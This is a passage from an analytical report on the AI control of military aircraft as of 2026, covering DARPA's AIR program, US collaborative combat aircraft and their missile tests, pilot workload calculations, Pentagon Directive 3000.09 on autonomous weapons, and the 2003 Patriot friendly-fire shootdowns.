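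DARPA's next program, AI Reinforcements (AIR), uses F-16s from the regular fleet. DARPA (2026) reports that engineers fitted the jets with a kit that lets the pilot flip a switch to change between human and AI control, and did not alter the jets' core software. On the program's first autonomous flight, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2026, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and took it back to land.

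Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed AIR, told Aerospace America that DARPA's earlier agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information. The new agents must use the same sensors and communications as an ordinary F-16, with no more information than its pilot would have. After basic flying, they are to practise dogfights, then longer-range fights, then two aircraft against two, and finally four against four, which Valpiani said may take a new pilot one to two years to master. The first flight tested little of this, but it established that the kit could pass control back and forth in a fleet aircraft. DARPA says hard questions remain about whether combat AI will perform well enough to be trusted.

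### Why some programs began with the dogfight

ACE gave dogfighting to software while humans still took off and landed, even though dogfighting is among the hardest things a fighter pilot does. One reason is that it suits reinforcement learning. DeMay and colleagues point out that a one-against-one fight has fixed rules that convert easily into rewards, and that a computer can run it much faster than real time. Another reason, according to Gray, was that the dogfight served as a demanding test of learned software in general. "Dogfighting was the problem to solve", he said, so that the team could start testing such systems in the air.

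The surroundings probably mattered as well. Above 10,000 feet in reserved airspace, a safety trip has time to steady the aircraft, and a manoeuvre that no human would have thought of may win a fight while endangering few people. Just after takeoff or on approach to an airport, the safety trip lacks that time and such a manoeuvre is a hazard. Van Timmeren said on the panel that an aircraft in controlled airspace must follow a prescribed route, and that nobody wants an AI there to decide to change altitude.

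ALIAS had to begin with routine flying because the kit was meant to let aircraft fly with fewer pilots, and it could not do that unless it could take off and land. The laboratory program that shared the X-62A with ACE also started with basic flying and navigation, because it was developing an advanced autopilot. Saab left close combat until later because it considers long-range fighting more important. The order in which these programs tested functions reflects each program's purpose and where a mistake could be contained, so it is a poor guide to which functions air forces will first entrust to software in service.

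### What a simulated shot can show

When an agent fires a simulated missile, a computer model calculates whether it would have hit. This is a reasonable test of whether the agent reached a good firing position, chose a sensible moment and stayed out of the opponent's reach. Testers can repeat the situation many times at little expense and without injuring anyone.

The result depends on the model's accuracy. If the model makes a missile slightly too accurate at long range, an agent that has trained on millions of simulated fights may learn to depend on that error. A simulated missile also can't jam on its rail. Because the test opponent has agreed to be the target, the agent doesn't have to tell an enemy from an airliner or a friendly aircraft unless the testers build that task into the exercise.

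Tests with simulated weapons provide even less evidence about authority. A wrong cue from Centaur over the Baltic kills nobody, so a pilot who accepts its cues there may not accept them in combat. The safety pilots' record on the X-62A is also limited, because it covers whether the aircraft flew safely and not whether its shots were justified. AIR's agents will also use simulated missiles. After the program ends, DARPA plans to transfer the agents to the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, which have no pilot aboard to switch the agents off.

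## Collaborative combat aircraft, 2019 to 2026

Software makes every control movement in a collaborative combat aircraft. There is no safety pilot aboard to take over when it makes a mistake, so people can intervene only by radio. The US Air Force has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. It wants them to begin entering service around the end of the decade (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Until then, the evidence about how decisions are divided between people and software comes from tests and official statements.

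### From Skyborg to production orders

The American program grew out of Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory software project. Skyborg was under way by 2018 and produced software that did not depend on any one airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. In April 2021 the Air Force flew the software on a small Kratos drone, the Mako, where it followed navigation commands, stayed inside a set area and kept within the aircraft's limits. That June the Air Force moved it to General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, a larger jet that later stood in for a CCA in several tests.

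Boeing's Australian division unveiled a jet drone in 2019 and flew it in 2021. The drone, which the Royal Australian Air Force now calls the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, was designed to fly with crewed fighters and radar aircraft.

Five companies competed to build the first American CCAs, and the Air Force chose General Atomics to build the YFQ-42A prototype and Anduril to build the YFQ-44A. The YFQ-42A was already flying when Anduril announced the YFQ-44A's first flight on 31 October 2025, FlightGlobal reported. A YFQ-42A later crashed in the California desert, and the type resumed flying in May 2026 after a month on the ground, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

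Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) dates the first production contracts for both aircraft to June 2026. The Air Force therefore committed to buying them before any fighter pilot is known to have commanded either from a cockpit. It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and an eventual fleet of 1,000.

### Why the Air Force buys flight software and mission autonomy separately

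Each aircraft runs two kinds of software. Flight software keeps it stable and safe in the air. Mission autonomy chooses its tactics and tasks. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit that is working out how to use CCAs, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his unit sees mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat". An order to take off passes through both:

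1. A human operator gives the order.
2. The mission autonomy instructs the flight software to take off.
3. The flight software sets the throttle and moves the control surfaces.

Flight software depends closely on the airframe, so it comes with the aircraft. Mission autonomy can come from another company because the government owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, the specification for connecting the two. Any compliant mission autonomy must be able to connect to the flight software of any compliant aircraft.

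The Air Force gave mission autonomy contracts to five companies and has named only some of them. It paired Collins Aerospace's Sidekick with the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind with the YFQ-44A. In February 2026, Sidekick flew the YFQ-42A for more than four hours under a ground operator, according to Military Times (2026). Later that month, a YFQ-44A flew under Hivemind and then switched in flight to Anduril's own Lattice software, which repeated the test points. Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) presents the flight as support for the Air Force's way of buying, which lets several suppliers compete to provide the software for one aircraft.

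Competition is one reason for the split. The Air Force can replace disappointing mission autonomy without replacing the aircraft, and a company that loses one round can compete again with better software. The split also makes updates easier, because Collins and Shield AI can revise their software without changing the flight software that basic safety depends on. Ben Bradley of Shield AI said that moving Hivemind to a new aircraft takes only weeks.

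The arrangement resembles the one on the X-62A, where engineers put safety limits outside the learned agent so that they could keep changing the agent. But flight software protects mainly against unsafe flying, so it would not stop the mission autonomy from sending a stable aircraft toward the wrong target.

Interchangeable software also means that the pilot directing it will have to relearn how far to trust it after a switch, or perhaps after a large update. Jensen acknowledged that the competing systems are neither the same nor completely equal. Standing permission that suited one version may be too broad for the next, although the aircraft looks the same. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expects the experimental unit's flights to show how such changes affect the drone and the pilot.

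### What the F-22 pilot commanded in October 2026

The Air Force practised on the MQ-20 drone first. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes how an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command one over the Nevada test range on 21 October 2025. The tablet worked through a new computing module in the F-22, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. Army Recognition reported another test, from Edwards Air Force Base in California, in which the F-22 sent the drone waypoints and tasks, including a combat air patrol (waiting in an area ready to intercept intruders) and a sequence for engaging an airborne threat.

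Crewed fighters then flew beside both new CCAs in the summer of 2026 but did not command them, so photographs of the formations are not evidence of teaming. D'Urso (2026), in *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35*, calls one of these flights preparation for controlling the drones from crewed aircraft.

The first known command of a CCA from a fighter came in early October. 曾 (2026) reports in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, that an F-22 and one YFQ-44A took off from Edwards and met in the air, where the F-22 pilot sent the drone updated mission plans by datalink. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot acted as a "quarterback", giving high-level directives that the drone's software interpreted and carried out. The software set the drone's path, speed and height.

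The aircraft, datalink and manoeuvres were real, but the combat tasks were simulated, and the Air Force reported no missile launch. It has not published the orders, and "high-level" could describe anything from patrolling an area to attacking a particular aircraft. The earlier MQ-20 tasks suggest what the pilot may have ordered, but the Air Force has not confirmed that the YFQ-44A received the same orders.

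The test went further than DARPA's 2004 trial in that the pilot of the single-seat F-22 had to both fly and give the orders. In 2004, an officer in the back seat of an F-15E gave the orders while someone else flew. But Łysoń (2026), in *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem*, points out that the Air Force did not disclose the link's range or delay, how often the pilot intervened, or how the workload would grow with more drones. Without those figures, the test shows that a lone pilot can redirect one drone in flight, but not that the pilot had attention to spare.

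### One sortie, decision by decision

Air Force operators ran the YFQ-44A in spring 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* quotes Jensen as saying that someone other than an engineer or test pilot controlled every sortie. Janes reports that the operators loaded mission plans, started the automatic taxi and takeoff, and gave the aircraft new tasks in flight.

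No published test has covered a whole combat mission, so the table combines these sorties with the F-22 test, the missile shots and other reported flights. Where official accounts are vague, the table shows the most likely division of decisions.

| Step | What a person decides | What software decides or does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | When to start | Steers along the planned route | YFQ-44A, flown by Air Force operators |
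| Takeoff | When to go | Flies the takeoff | YFQ-44A, flown by Air Force operators |
| Joining formation | Which aircraft to join | Works out the path and holds position | YFQ-44A met an F-22, and several CCAs have flown together |
| Avoiding collisions | Limits set before flight | Detects a conflict and moves away | Among the first things the Air Force tested, with no published results |
| Searching | The area or task | Flies the search and points the sensors | MQ-20 patrol, and simulated combat tasks on the YFQ-44A |
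| Manoeuvring for a shot | Which task to carry out | Chooses the approach | Air combat tactics flown by several CCAs |
| Weapons release | Whether to fire | Runs the launch sequence within set limits | One live shot by each American design, at digital targets |
| Return and landing | When to come home | Flies the return and lands | YFQ-44A, which Anduril describes as landing at the push of a button |

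Testing went in almost the reverse order of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, in which software flew the dogfights and a human pilot took off and landed. With nobody aboard, software has to take off before it can do anything else. Jensen compared the early flights to those of a student pilot who must show that they can stay in the assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft.

Avoiding other aircraft leaves as little time for approval as avoiding the ground does. But US Marines say that keeping wingman drones from hitting their crewed companions is still a challenge, according to a headline that Trevithick links to.

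Manoeuvring for a shot hands more judgement to software than any other decision in the table. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that by November 2026 Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still describes combat at that distance as the next step for AI, which now routinely flies mock dogfights at close range. As with Centaur over the Baltic, the software that picks the approach also determines which shots the human can approve.

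### Who authorised the missile shots

Four types of uncrewed wingman fired air-to-air missiles between November 2025 and November 2026.

| Aircraft | Date and place | Target | Who authorised the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma (Turkey) | November 2025, off the Black Sea coast | Jet-powered target drone, which the missile destroyed | Unclear |
| MQ-28 (Australia) | 8 December 2025, Woomera | Phoenix Jet target drone, which the missile destroyed | An operator aboard a crewed E-7A radar aircraft |
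| YFQ-44A (United States) | July 2026, Mojave Desert | Digital target | A human operator |
| YFQ-42A (United States) | November 2026, China Lake range | Digital target | A human operator, under the program's stated rule |

The Turkish and Australian shots tested more of the weapon than the American ones, though Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, treats them as similar. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes the YFQ-42A's target as digital. Firing at a digital target, which exists only as data, can establish that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the aircraft obeys the command, but the missile has nothing to hit. Of the four aircraft, only the YFQ-42A launched its missile from an internal bay. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) gives the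 place and month of that shot.

The Australian test has the clearest published chain of command. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025) reports that the missile destroyed its target. According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F fighter tracked the target and shared the data, while an operator on the E-7A supervised the MQ-28. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received permission from the E-7A and fired, so the person who approved the shot was airborne but was not flying the fighter.

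In Anduril's account of the YFQ-44A, quoted by TWZ, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed. The software did not need to find the target or judge whether it was an enemy, because the track already provided that information.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the program, says the tests help confirm that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Air Data News reconciles the two statements by saying that the human authorises the engagement and the aircraft then carries it out within the set limits.

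How much authority remains with the human depends on those limits. If a pilot approves firing at one identified aircraft within the next 30 seconds, the software may choose the exact moment, but the pilot has made the important decision. If the pilot instead approves firing at any aircraft that enters a certain area during the next ten minutes, the software chooses the targets. Both could fit the phrase "pilot-defined parameters", although the second is standing permission and is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's rule. The Air Force has not published the limits it used.

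The release also promises that the operator keeps command and control "at all times", which requires a working radio link. Łysoń expects a CCA that loses contact to keep flying safely and following some of its earlier instructions, but without new orders or target data. The operator could not then withdraw permission to fire. Having the permission expire after a few seconds would reduce that danger.

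### Emerald Flag, and plans in Britain and China

The Air Force scheduled its first large test of CCAs among many crewed aircraft for December 2026, in an exercise called Emerald Flag. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as a new opportunity to see how the drones work with crewed forces. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* adds that it is meant to advance the autonomy software. The exercise could provide data that the F-22 test lacked, including how often pilots intervene when they have their own mission to fly and other aircraft nearby.

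Britain has put a simpler aircraft into service first. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence dropped plans for Mosquito, a jet demonstrator meant to fly with fighters. In May 2025 the Royal Air Force introduced StormShroud, a small drone that jams enemy radars to protect F-35s and Typhoons. People on the ground operate it. A jammer is less troubling to put on a drone than a missile is, because an operator can switch the jammer off. In June 2025 the government's Strategic Defence Review called for a future force that mixes crewed and uncrewed combat aircraft.

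China showed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. That November, its air force released video of a GJ-11 stealth drone flying beside a J-20 fighter. It also has a two-seat J-20, and analysts have suggested that the second crew member could direct drones. These displays show that the aircraft exist and that some fly together but, like the American formation flights in the summer of 2026, they do not show that crewed aircraft control the drones. China has published too little about its drones' software and orders for outsiders to say how much it delegates to them.

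### How many drones can one pilot direct?

One reason to give each fighter more drones is that they can carry extra missiles. An F-22 carries six AIM-120s internally, and a Fury should eventually carry up to four. Łysoń calculates that an F-22 with two Furies would command 14 missiles. With eight Furies it would command 38, but the pilot would have to direct eight drones.

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

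drones per operator = (time a drone can be left alone + time per interaction) ÷ time per interaction

If each drone can fly for 16 seconds without attention and then needs 4 seconds of it, its full cycle is 20 seconds. One operator can therefore attend to (16 + 4) ÷ 4 = 5 drones before the first needs help again.

A fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly. If that takes half of the pilot's attention, only 10 seconds of every 20 remain for drones, and the answer falls to about 2.5. Trevithick reports that people have proposed ratios from three drones per crewed fighter to eight, and that the Air Force's current plan is not entirely clear. The formula shows what those ratios would require of a pilot who can give the drones half their attention:

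| Drones | Time each must manage alone, if an interaction takes 4 seconds | Time for each interaction, if each can manage alone for 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 5 | 36 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| 8 | 60 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

These inputs are examples, since nobody has published measured values for CCAs. Three drones per pilot is close to the limit in this example. Eight would require either software that can operate without the pilot's input for a full minute of combat or a pilot who can understand and answer each request in about a second.

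The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that drones need help one at a time. If a new missile site threatens all eight at once, a pilot who gives each drone 4 seconds of undivided attention will reach the last one after 28 seconds, when it will have flown 7 kilometres at 250 metres per second. A pilot who is also flying will take longer, and must remember what each drone was doing before deciding its next move.

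Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, gave a similar warning at a conference on 1 December 2026. He said that "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general, and that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected", referring to the planned network of aircraft and sensors. He proposed making the pilot's decisions simple and intuitive, as a phone hides complicated electronics behind a touchscreen.

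### From approving actions to approving plans

Better displays can raise the fan-out by shortening each interaction, and more capable software can raise it by lengthening the time between interactions. Lengthening that time helps most when the pilot approves a whole plan.

In the example above, the pilot spent 4 seconds approving each action, such as a turn or a change of search area. Suppose the pilot instead spends 12 seconds approving a plan under which the drone searches an area from the north, follows any aircraft it finds and withdraws if a missile site becomes active. The drone then needs no attention for three minutes. The fan-out is (180 + 12) ÷ 12 = 16, or eight if the pilot can give the drones only half their attention. The pilot can direct more than three times as many drones as in the earlier example, even though each decision takes three times as long.

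The drawback is that the pilot approves events that have not happened yet. In three minutes at 250 metres per second, the drone covers 45 kilometres and may meet aircraft, weather or defences that the pilot did not foresee and the plan does not cover. A higher ratio of drones to pilots therefore pushes an air force from approval before action toward standing permission, even if nobody has found new reasons to trust the software. The pilot's consent remains meaningful if the plan has clear limits and the drone reports when it reaches one, but much less so if the plan is long and its limits are vague.

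Weapons are harder to fit into this arrangement. If a person must approve every shot separately, longer plans can't reduce the number of approvals, and that person may have to decide on shots for several drones within the same few seconds. An air force that wants eight drones per pilot will be tempted to have shots approved in advance as part of the plan as well.

Simple displays have a similar drawback. A screen with one recommended plan and an accept button is quick to use, but it may omit information that would have led the pilot to refuse. Cropsey seems aware of this, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that airmen must be able to "intuitively assess the inputs and the outputs" of the software. Jensen wants to question the software after each flight through a language model that would explain what the software did and why. That could help pilots judge the software better the next time,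 but it would come too late for decisions made during the flight.

### The case for fewer drones or a second person

Air forces could accept a lower ratio of drones to pilots. Even three Furies would raise the missiles under an F-22 pilot's command from six to 18. With fewer drones, the pilot would have more time for each and a better chance of noticing that one had misinterpreted an order. But carrying the same number of missiles would require more crewed fighters and more pilots, who take years to train. Lower ratios make most sense for missions in which a wrong decision could do serious harm, such as fighting near airliners or friendly aircraft. A pilot might reasonably direct more drones when they only have to jam radars or act as decoys.

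A second crew member who gave the drones full attention would double the fan-out in the example from 2.5 to five, without any new authority for the software. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the Air Force is considering pairing CCAs with the two-seat F-15E and F-15EX as well as with single-seat fighters. However, a second crew member puts another life at risk on each flight, and the two must spend time keeping each other informed, as Apache crews do.

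The second person could also sit in another aircraft, as the E-7A operator did in Australia's missile test. The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another in flight, so a busy pilot could hand one to someone with more time. For now, the Air Force plans to pair its CCAs only with the F-22, which has a single seat, so anyone who helps its pilot will have to use a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam.

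## Who may decide to fire: weapons rules from 2012 to 2026

The US Air Force has promised that only a human operator will decide when a CCA releases a weapon. That is stricter than the Pentagon-wide policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and makes senior officials review certain weapons before the services develop or field them. The directive has never required a person to approve every shot, although officers and officials have described it as if it did.

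### What the directive required in 2012

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), does not define "appropriate". It sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and choose the moment to fire.
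- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It belongs in this category even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

A weapon that fires unless a human vetoes the shot is therefore autonomous under the directive, although many people would say it has a human "on the loop".

The directive allowed three kinds of weapon to go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process. The first was any semi-autonomous weapon. The second was supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle manually, provided they did not select people as targets. The third was non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, used against equipment.

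Three senior officials had to approve any other autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They had to confirm, among other things, that the weapon would complete an attack within the time its commander intended or, if it could not, would stop or ask for further instructions. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive all but the legal part of the review.

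The directive therefore prohibits very little. As Lawfare explains, it only determines which types of system need extra scrutiny and doesn't ban or permit any specific type.

### What changed in 2023

A revision in 2017 only updated titles and references. The first substantial rewrite, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The Pentagon's own announcement, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described the core of the policy as unchanged. Breaking Defense likewise found no major new limits in it, although it had grown from 15 pages to 24. Several smaller changes matter for uncrewed wingmen:

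- A "specific target group" now means a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A general class of target, or a particular model of aircraft, does not qualify.
- Weapons must keep their attacks within an intended area as well as an intended time.
- Supervised autonomous weapons may defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, such as incoming missiles, without senior review.
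- A reviewed autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval.
- A rule about armed drones that lose their communications has gone.

The requirement for a new review could affect the Air Force's plan to swap one company's mission autonomy for another's. If a CCA had passed review as an autonomous weapon, a new supplier's software might require another review. A CCA that attacks only targets chosen by an operator would not need that review before or after a swap, though the new software would still need testing.

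The rewrite also dropped the explicit exception that barred waivers of legal review, though another paragraph still requires the services to carry out these reviews. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a congressional text, calls for the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain it.

Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. Breaking Defense reports that, as of 2019, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The public therefore can't tell whether the reviewers have examined a CCA.

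### A mistake that officials also make

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, said he was "simply wrong".

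As late as June 2026, a Pentagon official misdescribed Directive 3000.09, saying that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe how American forces have behaved, but the directive defines a category of weapon that can select and attack targets with nobody in the loop, and provides a process for approving it. If the Air Force dropped its promise about CCAs, the directive would not stop it from seeking approval for one that chose its own targets.

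The 2023 version of the directive may be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also kept commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide.

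### Applying the rules to an uncrewed wingman

The category depends on the order that the drone is built to carry out.

| Order to the drone | Category under the 2023 directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at the lead aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack that flight of four | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any fighter of a certain model in this area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at you, while an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
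| Jam any enemy radar that comes on | Autonomous, but non-lethal and used against equipment | No |

A drone intended to carry out several of these orders needs review if any one of them requires it. An "attack anything of this type" mode is therefore enough to require review, even if pilots rarely select it.

If an F-22 pilot marks one enemy aircraft and a drone chooses its approach and when to launch a missile, the directive classifies the weapon as semi-autonomous. An operator selected the target, and the directive allows software to time the shot.

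The directive does not specify how much the pilot must know before selecting a target. If the drone's software finds an aircraft, labels it hostile and puts it at the top of a list, and the pilot presses "accept" two seconds later, an operator has still selected the target. The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum time or evidence for the decision. The 2023 rewrite may have made this less clear. It changed the definition of target selection from the 2012 wording, the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, to the "identification" of a target for engagement, which software often does.

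If the pilot designates a particular flight of four fighters, the drone may decide which to attack first and still count as semi-autonomous. If the pilot instead approves attacks on any fighter that enters an area, the drone counts as autonomous because the approval covers a general class of target. It then needs senior review unless one of the exemptions for defence applies.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan considers it unclear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if the swarm then broke the laws of war.

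Aircraft scatter much faster. After two minutes, a fighter flying at 250 metres per second can be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. A drone that has tracked all four aircraft continuously can still tell which ones the pilot approved, but if it has lost them and found four similar aircraft, it is in effect selecting new targets. The directive has no rule on continuous tracking, although its limits on time and area would cover some of these cases.

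Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could still attack targets that an authorised human had selected before communications failed. It had to be designed not to attack any others after the link was lost.

The 2023 version omits that sentence, but the practical change may be small. A drone intended to choose new targets whenever its link fails has an autonomous mode, which normally requires senior review. Under the general limits, which still apply, a weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time and area must stop or get further instructions from an operator. A drone without a link can't get instructions, so it must stop.

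The text does not settle how long an approval lasts, or what the drone should do if the situation changes but stays within the approved limits. For example, an airliner may approach, or the pilot may learn that the target is friendly but be unable to call off the attack. The directive incorporates a Pentagon principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but does not explain how to do so without a radio link.

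A drone may qualify for the supervised defence exemption because it was designed to let an operator intervene, but nobody can intervene during jamming. The directive does not make clear whether the drone may keep defending itself then.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The power to stop a weapon may offer little protection, as friendly-fire incidents involving the American Patriot air-defence system showed nine years before the first directive. Patriot's radar and computers classify approaching objects, and in automatic mode the system fires unless its crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

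The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired to protect themselves. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes that had combined:

- The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad.
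- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed.
- The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but nothing on the display gave them a reason to do so.

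On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who later led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode. According to Scharre, this removed the last barrier to firing, and the missiles launched without a separate human decision to shoot.

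In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, of which Patriot engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With those numbers, even very accurate software is dangerous. If it mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned to trust the display would have no reason to expect so many false alarms.

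The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this. A confirmation button alone would have done little to protect the Tornado's crew, because the operators would have relied on information from the same computer that had made the mistake. For a pilot approving a drone's shot, an independent source of information, such as a track from a radar aircraft, would probably be a better safeguard than an extra confirmation step.

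### Three views of where human judgment belongs

People who want a human decision for each engagement appeal to conscience and accountability. "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS. Senator Ruben Gallego argued that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill, and so to go to war. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewritten directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The group favours "meaningful human control", which many campaigners take to mean control over each individual attack. The Air Force's stated rule for CCAs is close to this position but applies to only one program.

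The Patriot cases are a problem for this view. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the final say, so a person can decide each shot, as the rule requires, and still add little judgment. In a large missile attack, a defender may not even have time to decide each shot. Supporters can answer that air forces should give operators better information and, where possible, more time, and should allow exceptions only for defence against incoming weapons. That answer works less well when an enemy has jammed the link to a wingman, because a better display can't help a pilot who receives no data from it.

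In the Pentagon's position, human judgment comes earlier, when a commander decides where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what. Software then acts within those limits. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the standard of appropriate judgment was deliberately vague because the right amount depends on the environment. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed limits on target type, area and duration in 2021, but it would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably.

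This arrangement is standing permission applied to weapons, so it also depends on how tight the limits are. Human Rights Watch criticizes the directive's terms as ambiguous. As combat speeds up, officials could gradually accept less human judgment as appropriate without changing the directive's wording.

Responsibility is also a problem. ICRAC's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that if the directive works as intended, commanders and operators are responsible for obeying the laws of war. ICRAC is an international group of academics that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons. It is fair to hold a commander responsible for a carelessly drawn boundary, but harder to justify blaming one for an unforeseeable mistake inside a careful boundary.

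Supporters of wider machine authority point first to the vulnerability of the radio link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's drones, because most become useless once jamming, terrain or distance breaks it. Human control also limits how many drones can be used, since a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike takes three to six people to get one small drone to its target. Bondar and Mande argue that the United States must start experimenting, because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from each engagement.

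They still want regulation, but with a definition of an autonomous weapon in the directive that covers both the drones and the command software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them. For CCAs, this would include software on the ground or in another aircraft that told the drones what to attack.

Their evidence about Russia is mixed. They write that nobody has fielded complete autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Their argument about learning is also stronger for exercises, where they recommend starting, than for combat. An enemy who can jam a drone's link can also mislead its sensors with decoys and false signals when nobody can correct it. The Patriot system had wide authority because missile attacks are fast, and that authority became dangerous when many friendly aircraft were flying.

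A wingman without a link can still be useful with limited authority. It could complete an attack that a pilot approved moments earlier, defend itself against incoming missiles, or go home. Wider authority would mainly let it hunt for new targets, the task with the greatest risk of misidentification. Whether to grant that authority therefore depends on how often jamming would prevent important attacks and how well the software can identify aircraft when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Published tests of CCAs do not establish either.

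### Talks at the United Nations

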